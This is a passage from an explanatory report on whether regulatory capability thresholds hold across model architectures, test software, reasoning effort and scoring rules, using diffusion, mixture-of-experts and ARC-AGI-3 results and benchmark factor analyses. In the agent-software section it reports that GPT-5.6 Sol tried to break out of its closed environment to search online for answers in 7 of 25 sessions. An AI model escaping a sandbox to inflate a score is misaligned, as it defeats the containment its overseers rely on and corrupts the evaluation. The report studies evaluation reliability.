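Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once, have so far differed from models that work from left to right mainly in how much computation they need for training. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters to find out how much more computation a diffusion model needs to predict text as well as a left-to-right model.

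A diffusion model that works on the whole text at once needed 12.8 times as much training compute (17.8 times with an older scoring method). Most large diffusion models now work in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. With blocks of 32 tokens and a network design that needs less compute, the multiple was 7.8, and with blocks of 4 it was 3.0. Smaller blocks bring the model closer to writing from left to right, so "diffusion" covers a range of designs whose training compute differs by about a factor of four. Wang and colleagues report that better text prediction carried over to higher benchmark scores. This is consistent with a difference in level of capability, which a threshold on test scores can account for.

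Models with different architectures may differ in how varied their output is. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained one left-to-right model and one masked diffusion model on the same data for the same number of steps. In 1,000 samples from each, the diffusion model produced 934 different openings and the left-to-right model produced 33, though the diffusion model's text was less fluent.

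Variety in a model's output could matter for risk, because an attacker can try many times. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If a second model has the same success rate but its attempts are nearly identical, its chance stays close to 5%. A test that allows only one attempt would score the two models the same. The experiment is only weak evidence that large models differ in this way, because different openings don't necessarily lead to different solutions, and users can make a left-to-right model's output more varied by changing its sampling settings.

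### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, total size and computation per token can vary separately. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, used this to separate memorisation from reasoning. They trained sets of models under fixed compute budgets, varying the total number of parameters, the number active at once and the number of experts the router chose.

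Memorisation improved as total parameters increased. Reasoning was best at an intermediate ratio of training tokens to parameters, so adding experts without adding data can eventually make reasoning worse. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time changed these patterns. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) had already concluded that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a fact can be stored in an expert that the router activates only when needed, whereas each step of reasoning depends on the parameters active at that step.

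This difference in profile matters more in practice than the recall gap, because mixture-of-experts is now a standard design for leading models, while large recurrent models usually include some attention. If a biology threshold were based on an exam that mostly rewards knowing facts, a model with many experts would reach it before a dense model that is equally good at working out why an experiment failed. That order would be correct if novices are held back by missing facts, since the model with more experts would then be more dangerous, but if the obstacle is troubleshooting, the exam would rank the models wrongly. Separate cut-offs for knowledge and troubleshooting would avoid the problem.

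### The Tiny Recursive Model

A threshold can go badly wrong when its test is only a proxy for the ability of interest, as a very small network shows. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which solves puzzles from ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It has 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the 8-billion-parameter models above.

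The network starts with the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, all in the form of numbers. It then repeats two steps:

1. z ← f(x, y, z), carried out n times
2. y ← f(y, z)

The network first revises its notes, then uses them to improve the answer, for up to 16 rounds. If n is 6, 16 rounds run the same small network f at least 112 times, which gives the depth of a much larger network without the extra parameters. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes f as a stack of ordinary transformer blocks, so the novelty is in the loop. An earlier puzzle solver, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two separate networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than many commercial language models.

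If a regulator had used ARC-AGI-1 to measure general reasoning and set a threshold at 40%, both puzzle solvers would have crossed it, although they are harmless and can't read a sentence or write code. Many commercial language models, which can do both and could help an attacker, would have scored below it.

The puzzle solvers differed from language models even more in training than in design, so architecture alone didn't cause this. A language model's score on ARC-AGI is some evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems in general, while a network trained only on such puzzles may have no ability beyond them. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines two other parts of the set-up that may contribute to the score: telling the network which puzzle it is working on, and using extra computation during the test.

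A threshold based on the dangerous task itself would avoid this error, because the Tiny Recursive Model would score zero on planning a cyberattack. Such a test would also identify an equally small network that someone had trained for a narrow but harmful purpose.

### How far the results reach

The experiments measured copying, exam knowledge, coding and mathematics, not the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, so any link to the abilities that thresholds cover is an inference. Merrill and colleagues say they have not considered what switching to a hybrid means for safety.

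The inference is easiest to draw for recall. An AI system carrying out a cyberattack may have to reuse a long password or encryption key that it saw thousands of tokens earlier, and a single wrong character makes the key useless. A purely recurrent model would probably fail at this step even if it matched a transformer's average performance. A hybrid model, or a system that can save the key to a file and read it back, would have much less difficulty.

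All the models in these controlled experiments also took far less computation to train than the models that thresholds are meant to catch. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Olmo Hybrid took about 2.6 × 10²³, or roughly 1/40 of that threshold. Allen-Zhu's largest models took roughly 5 × 10²², or about 1/200, and the largest budget in Wang and colleagues' main comparison of diffusion models was 10²⁰, or 1/100,000.

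Small experiments can miss differences that appear at larger scale. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, which trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures were too small to distinguish from chance variation, and several became clear only with ten times as many tokens. Some abilities are still out of reach at 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu told models when Ann was born and that Bob was born in the same year, along with similar facts about two other pairs, then asked for Bob's birth year without letting them write out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. When all architectures score close to chance on a test, their similar scores are not evidence that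 they are equally capable.

Training every new design at full scale is too expensive, since a single 8-billion-parameter run cost Allen-Zhu about $100,000. Researchers can instead train models of under 100 million parameters on artificial material rich in one skill and see how quickly each design learns it, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost. Such small runs predicted several of the differences that later appeared in the large models. In one comparison, a transformer with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect at following chains of linked names, while three recurrent designs struggled to reach 99% accuracy on chains of one or two links. Evaluators could use this method to find a new architecture's likely weak points before anyone builds a large version, and choose test questions accordingly. They would still have to test the large model to learn whether it had crossed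 a threshold.

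## Experiments that change only the test set-up

A regulator would test a finished model using particular software and settings, and those choices can change its score as much as a different architecture does. Researchers can measure this effect by keeping a model's parameters fixed and changing only the test set-up. The architecture and training then stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the set-up.

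### ARC-AGI-3 under two set-ups

The largest effects come from a set of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median among the human testers who finished it. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than that median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so "human level" on this test could mean either 48% or 100%.

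ARC Prize reports results from two set-ups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it writes for itself. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the latest scores:

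| | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't specify the set-up. The table's figures for the other two models match their adapted scores, so Fable's figure is very probably an adapted score too.

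On the adapted set-up, all three models cross both a 75% and a 90% threshold. On the standard set-up, only Fable crosses 75% and none cross 90%. If a regulator mixed the two set-ups, using Astra's headline score of 100% and Fable's standard score, a 90% threshold would restrict Astra but not Fable, even though Fable scores higher than Astra on the standard set-up and almost the same on the adapted one.

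Astra's two-point lead on the adapted set-up is too small to mean much, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

### What the adapted set-up changes

OpenAI found the main cause in July 2026, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. Like other reasoning models, Sol writes private reasoning before each move. The official software deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

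OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises older history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developer trained and deployed it. ARC Prize has kept the standard set-up because it wants a like-for-like comparison and thinks a truly general system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable for a research benchmark, but OpenAI's is stronger for a safety threshold, since someone planning an attack would use the product with its normal settings.

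The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts help from general settings that every customer can use, but not from software written for this benchmark. He conceded that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

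Without such labels, people compare scores from different set-ups. OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the first score came from public games with OpenAI's settings and the second from undisclosed games with the standard settings. The problem recurred when GPT-6 Astra launched in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI promoted the model's adapted score of 99.9%. Its standard score was 62.7%.

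### How much computation to allow

Most developers now let users choose how much a model reasons before answering. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both set-ups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapted: score | Adapted: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
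| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points on the standard set-up, where a little reasoning gives a lower score than none, but by only three points on the adapted set-up. An evaluator who used maximum effort with the standard software would conclude that the model can score at most about 63%, but the same model scores 97% with the adapted software and no extra reasoning.

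The costs also make it difficult to give each model the same budget. The standard test cost least at maximum effort, presumably because the model needed fewer moves. Under a $30,000 limit, only the maximum-effort run would have finished on the standard set-up, while all six would have finished on the adapted one. ARC Prize's written policy caps a run at $10,000, and all of these runs exceeded that.

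Scores for Anthropic's models vary less with effort where ARC Prize has measured them, but a threshold can still fall between the scores at two settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum, so it would cross a 90% line only at maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 97.5% at both settings. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, so the leaderboard lists its 30.2% alongside a score that Sol got at maximum effort.

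Lowering effort by one step can also change how model families rank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Fable 5.2 leads a broad index of AI ability at maximum effort but ties with its rivals at 62 points when effort is one step lower.

Testers can also use more computation by letting a model attempt each problem many times. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, using 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's grand prize required a score of 85%, which o3 exceeded only in the run with more computation.

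Extra computation usually brings smaller and smaller gains, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Evaluators could therefore add computation until a model's score levels off. But the GPT-6 Astra results show that the score can level off far below what the same model would achieve with different software.

### Agent software

Agent software lets a model act over many steps, for example by running code and saving files. Several teams tried GPT-5.6 Sol with different software on the same 25 public games in the summer of 2026:

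| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official software | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Jeremy Berman's coding environment | 73.7% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Berman, an independent developer, gave the model a place to write and run code, a command for making moves, and a log of the game so far, but no instructions specific to the games. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Opus 5 used the same software and wrote 269 small programs, including working simulators of nine of the games. It scored 96.2% with one try per game and 99.3% with two. The whole run cost $540.

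Sol took about three times as many actions as Opus 5. It tried to break out of its closed environment to look for answers online in 7 of its 25 sessions, which Opus 5 never did. If the environment had been less secure, Sol might have scored higher without being any better at the games.

Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, is more directive. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use the program to plan its moves. A pair of Claude models scored 99.0% with Schema, less than four points ahead of Sol. The gap between the two families was more than 22 points with Berman's software. Part of the difference between these gaps comes from scoring, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result.

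These comparisons are between model families and don't show that architecture causes the gap, but they do show that a gap measured with one piece of software may be due mostly to that software. This matters when judging unfamiliar designs such as diffusion language models. Inception, a company that builds them, has one entry in ARC Prize's table, Mercury 3 Preview, which scored 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3. Mercury would need to be tested with software that suits it before its result could be evidence about whether diffusion models can handle long interactive tasks. Meta's Muse Spark Open has similar scores (57.5% and 0.42%), and Sol's rise from 13% to 95% shows that a low score on ARC-AGI-3 can be a poor measure of what a model can do.

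Software can also supply the ability that a test is meant to measure. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, using hand-built software that contained knowledge of the game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Berman's software contained no such knowledge. Evaluators can tell the two kinds of software apart by withholding some tasks until the software is finished.

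Good software doesn't require a large company. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on a single graphics card. The system reached 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in a nine-hour run. Changes to the set-up may not fully explain this score, because it may have come from the one of two final entries that switched to further-trained parameters partway through. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can make the same kinds of improvement, long after the developer has finished testing.

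### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Scores can also change when the model, software and questions stay the same, because testers have to decide what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

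If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on this stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues then multiply the results for the four variants, which gives the chance that all 16 answers in a group are right.

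The five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires 16 right answers in a row to the same question, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five would pass a 90% threshold on the first measure, but not all would on the second. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual average of 85.8% is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text, so a larger computing budget wouldn't remove most of these failures.

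Differences between models almost disappear if one success in several attempts is enough. Kelly and colleagues plot results for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was between 98.5% and 100% for every model, while the chance of getting all 16 right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models each succeed 60% of the time on average. The first has a 60% chance of success on each try at any task, while the second always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The first scores 97% if one success in four tries is enough, but 13% if all four tries must succeed. The second scores 60% either way.

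The right measure depends on the harm. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can easily try many times, so one success is enough. Consistency matters more when a failed attempt uses up scarce laboratory materials or alerts the defenders. A threshold should therefore state the number of attempts along with the score.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question in Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of a panel of Gemini, Claude and GPT models had got it wrong, so the test targets mistakes that those three families tend to make. A model with a different architecture might do well because the test does not target the mistakes it typically makes. Making such a test fair would require adding a model with the new architecture to the panel and collecting questions that it gets wrong.

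### Three rules for a fair test

A fair comparison could mean giving every model an identical set-up, putting equal effort into each model, or looking for the best performance that each model can achieve. These rules lead to different verdicts.

An identical set-up measures how well models work with one shared interface. It is useful for research because it is cheap, easy to repeat and hard to manipulate, but it favours models whose training matches the interface. Switching from the adapted set-up to the standard one lowers Fable 5.2's score by about 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. Designs that store information in some form other than text could lose even more. For example, a recurrent model's internal summary might still contain facts from messages that the software has deleted, but only if the software saves the summary between requests, which a plain text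 interface doesn't do.

Giving each model equal effort measures what a team with given resources can get out of it, but the unit of effort is hard to choose. Equal spending favours cheap models, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models match Anthropic's best scores at a far lower price in most of the charts OpenAI has published. Equal hours of expert work favour model families that the experts already know.

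Scoring a model by its best achievable performance measures how dangerous it could become when skilled people use it. On a leaderboard, this rule rewards developers who invest in elicitation. It suits a safety threshold best, because attackers can choose whichever set-up works for them. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to match the effort of a realistic adversary supports this rule and sensibly limits it, since a test doesn't need to allow for a budget that no attacker has. Chollet's ban on specialised software would be a mistake in a safety test, because an attacker may well build software specifically for breaking into networks. Evaluators should build such software too, as long as they try it on tasks that its builders haven't seen.

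The objection to this rule is that nobody can prove they have found the best set-up, so two evaluators may reach different verdicts on the same model. The Forum also asks for consistent protocols, which seems to favour an identical set-up. But a protocol can standardise how evaluators search for the best set-up, even if they end up with a different one for each model. It could fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the hours of expert work and the kinds of software to try, and then count each model's best score. Evaluators could also run the standard set-up, as ARC Prize does, to show how much the search added to the score.

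The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that developers could not instead test every model on the standard set-up and rely on a single safety margin below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the margin is 20 points, so that a standard score of 70% counts as crossing. Fable would cross, as would Astra by 0.3 points, but Argon would not, although it scores 97.5% on the adapted set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed a margin of more than 76 points on the public games, a gap that Zeng and colleagues had closed by the end of the month in which ARC Prize first listed the model.

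OpenAI looked for better settings because its model had done badly on a test where high scores are good publicity. A developer whose model scores low on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons has no such incentive, since a higher score would bring new duties. The search for a better set-up therefore needs to be an explicit requirement, preferably done by someone who gains nothing from a low score.

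## What tables of benchmark scores show about model families

Public tables of benchmark scores cover hundreds of models, while controlled experiments cover only a few at a time. The tables can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, but they show whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. That pattern must largely hold for a single score to represent a model's general capability.

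### How researchers reduce a table to a few dimensions

Principal component analysis replaces many benchmark scores with a few weighted sums that keep most of the differences between models. It usually goes like this:

1. Rescale each benchmark so that all of them have the same average and spread.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the first component.
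3. Find the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and so on.
4. Shuffle each column at random, repeat the analysis, and keep only the components that are larger than those from the shuffled tables.

If there are K benchmarks and each pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five benchmarks with r = 0.71 give a share of 77%. The share is 20% for five unrelated benchmarks and 50% for two unrelated ones, so it means little without the number of benchmarks.

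Factor analysis also assumes that each score results from abilities that several benchmarks share, called factors, plus a part specific to that benchmark, which it sets aside. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the same table of 60 models and 44 tasks. The two methods ranked the models quite differently, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.73 on matching dimensions.

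Researchers call a dimension a general factor when it has positive weights on nearly every test and accounts for much of the variation in scores. Psychologists have found such a factor in human test scores for more than a century.

### One large component and "Claudiness"

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a component analysis of Epoch's own collection of benchmark scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive and fairly even weights, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

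The next component is only just larger than chance would produce. These benchmarks have the largest weights in it:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
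| VPCT | Predicts physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic deliberately gave Claude this profile by focusing on coding and other agentic work. If so, the difference would come from training, not architecture. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so each family's strengths may have changed since.

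A Claude model and a GPT model with the same general score could therefore have differed in how well they carried out a long task on a computer. That difference matters more for a cyberattack threshold than the general score.

Epoch AI also measured how closely benchmarks agree in ranking models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Epoch AI considers this high agreement and uses it to justify combining benchmarks into one index.

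If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that catches the top tenth of models on one benchmark will catch about 46% of the top tenth on a benchmark from another category, or about 57% if the second benchmark is from the same category. Chance alone would give 10%. A general score is therefore a useful guide to which models are strong at cyberattacks, for example, but a regulator who relied on it could miss half of the strongest models.

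### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of them.

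Benchmark scores may rise together because the abilities they measure have a common cause, or only because developers train models for all of them at once. Benchmark tables would look much the same either way, but a threshold on a general score would be far safer in the first case. A model with a high general score would then have the dangerous abilities too, and a model with a low score would lack them. In the second case, the score predicts dangerous abilities only as long as developers keep training models that way. A developer could remove virology from the training data and leave the general score almost unchanged, or a small group could train a model almost entirely on breaking into networks.

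Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that spending could also produce skills that carry over to other tasks. The early success of language models is evidence against the contingent world, because training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

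The experiments described earlier support a mixture of general and separate abilities. The Tiny Recursive Model has only one ability, so abilities can clearly exist separately. And the lead of newer models on two benchmarks nearly vanished once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice, which suggests that part of the improvement came from developers preparing models for particular tests.

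Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it follow the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Tests of dangerous abilities might work well, since developers have little commercial reason to train for them.

### Studies that find several abilities

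*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, text prediction and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The models were mostly from the GPT-3 period and the statistical fit was poor, so the exact number of factors is mainly of historical interest. It still matters that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at text prediction (−0.50), because this suggests that a training step may move two abilities in opposite directions without changing the architecture.

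Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in benchmark scores, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Two of their models had almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but very different profiles across the eight factors. The factors stayed much the same when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models. Some factors are weakly defined, however, and no task has a weight above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement.

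The number eight also depends on a common rule of thumb, which is to keep any dimension that explains more variance than a single benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, warns that this rule keeps too many dimensions when there are few models. A dimension can also be real without having an obvious meaning. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that five components explained about 97% of the variance in 32 benchmarks, but could not match them to clear topics.

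*CogArena* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of separate abilities more stringently. It adapted 13 psychology experiments for language models and sorted them into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, theory of mind (working out what others believe) and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). Across 55 open models, 77 of the 78 correlations between tasks were positive, and the first component explained 50% of the variance. The average correlation was 0.50 between tasks in the same group and 0.42 between tasks in different groups.

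That gap fell from 0.08 to 0.01 when Hou and colleagues compared each model only with others in its family. The little structure they found seems to come from differences between families, as with Claudiness, though the uncertainty is large. Scoring each task by the effect psychologists look for, instead of by accuracy, reversed the gap and cut the first component to about 40%.

They also predicted a model's score on one task from its scores on the others, fitting the method without one family at a time and then testing it on that family. The predictions were slightly worse with the five groups than with the general component alone. This result is the most relevant to an unfamiliar model, and it favours a general score over a profile of five abilities.

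Hou and colleagues gave 12 models written aids, such as a format for keeping track of items in memory. If the five abilities are separate, a memory aid should help most on memory tasks. The effect of an aid was only about 2 percentage points better on tasks that matched it than on other tasks, and on average the models did slightly worse with an aid than without one.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer calls this "real architectural divergence" and attributes it to mixture-of-experts designs, longer reasoning, tools and specialised training for coding. Of these causes, only mixture-of-experts is an architecture in the sense used here.

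The decline itself is uncertain. Each period has just seven models, and with seven models a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.99. The earlier period is also twice as long, so it includes a wider range of models, which raises correlations even if nobody is specialising. Krakauer says that models within a period are too close in time for general progress to matter, but he also estimates that scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, were rising by 34 points a year.

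Krakauer's second component never passed the shuffling test. The studies agree on one large dimension, but the number and meaning of the small ones change with the method, the scoring and the set of models.

### Old and new models in one table

A table that covers several years mixes weak old models with strong new ones. Almost any two benchmarks will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, which raises the correlation between their scores. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, since some of its columns include models as old as GPT-2.

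To estimate the effect of pooling old and new models, Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, so that each model was compared with others of its date. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Pooling therefore exaggerates the general factor but doesn't create it.

The problem is worse for a regulator, who has to distinguish between models that are all close to the threshold. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across all models, the correlation is only about 0.47 among models with half the usual spread in ability. A general score will quite reliably distinguish this year's models from those of three years ago, but it will be much less reliable for comparing this year's models with each other.

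### Size mistaken for ability

Larger models tend to do better at most things, so a general factor may partly measure size. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores on 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

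An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's own method, which includes model size, produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%. He concludes that the dominant factor largely reflected model size.

His results suggest another cause. The new method also assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a linear one. A version with the S-shape but without model size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the shape of the curve seems to account for most of the change. The size of a general factor depends partly on an assumption about units, and, as Lewis argues, benchmarks provide no basis for that assumption.

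Whether a score should be corrected for model size depends on what the score is used for. If larger models are better at helping an attacker, a score that reflects size is still a good warning, and correcting for size would discard useful information. But the relation between size and ability can differ between architectures. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, can gain in memorisation without gaining as much in reasoning. A general factor that worked because dense transformers gain both abilities together as they grow could be misleading for such a model.

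### Missing scores and shared ancestors

Nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap by averaging the scores of the five most similar models, with more weight on the closest. This is a standard technique, but it makes an unusual model look normal. Suppose a new design matches several transformers on every benchmark it has been tested on, but would fail a long-document test it hasn't been given. The filled-in score will come from the transformers, and the table will then count as evidence that the new design fits the usual pattern.

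Fewer than half the cells in Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks have a score, and restricting it to complete results left only 19 models and five benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard has complete scores on six benchmarks for thousands of models, but it leaves out the closed models that thresholds mostly concern.

Most of the table's entries are modified copies of a few base models, further trained or merged with one another. If 4,000 entries came from 40 base models, 100 from each, and scores from the same base had a correlation of 0.8, the table would hold about as much information as 50 independent models. Popular base models would also dominate the results, so a general factor might mostly describe two or three families.

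In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for ancestry in data on more than 1,500 of these models by controlling for the base model. They found that general problem-solving improves instruction-following, which in turn improves mathematical reasoning. If they are right, the answer lies between Epoch AI's two worlds, since the abilities are distinct but a gain in one carries over to the next. They inferred the direction of cause and effect using statistical assumptions, including that the relationships are linear, rather than experiments that changed one ability and measured the others.

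### How much of the variation comes from architecture

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closest to answering this. They divided the variation in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then had more than 4,000 models, among several possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 43.1% |
| Who contributed the model | 8.6% |
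| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Type of later training or release | 1.9% |
| Later training affects some benchmarks more than others | 4.9% |
| Contributor affects some benchmarks more than others | 3.7% |
| Architecture affects some benchmarks more than others | 2.9% |

The remaining 31% comes from more complicated combinations and from variation that the analysis can't explain.

The 4.2% means that some architectures do better on all benchmarks. That isn't a problem for a single threshold, because a better model should cross it first. The 2.9% could make a threshold unfair, because it means that the ranking of architectures depends on the benchmark. But it is small, and smaller than the corresponding figure for later training. Differences between contributors explain twice as much as differences between architectures, probably because contributors use different data, computing budgets and training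 recipes.

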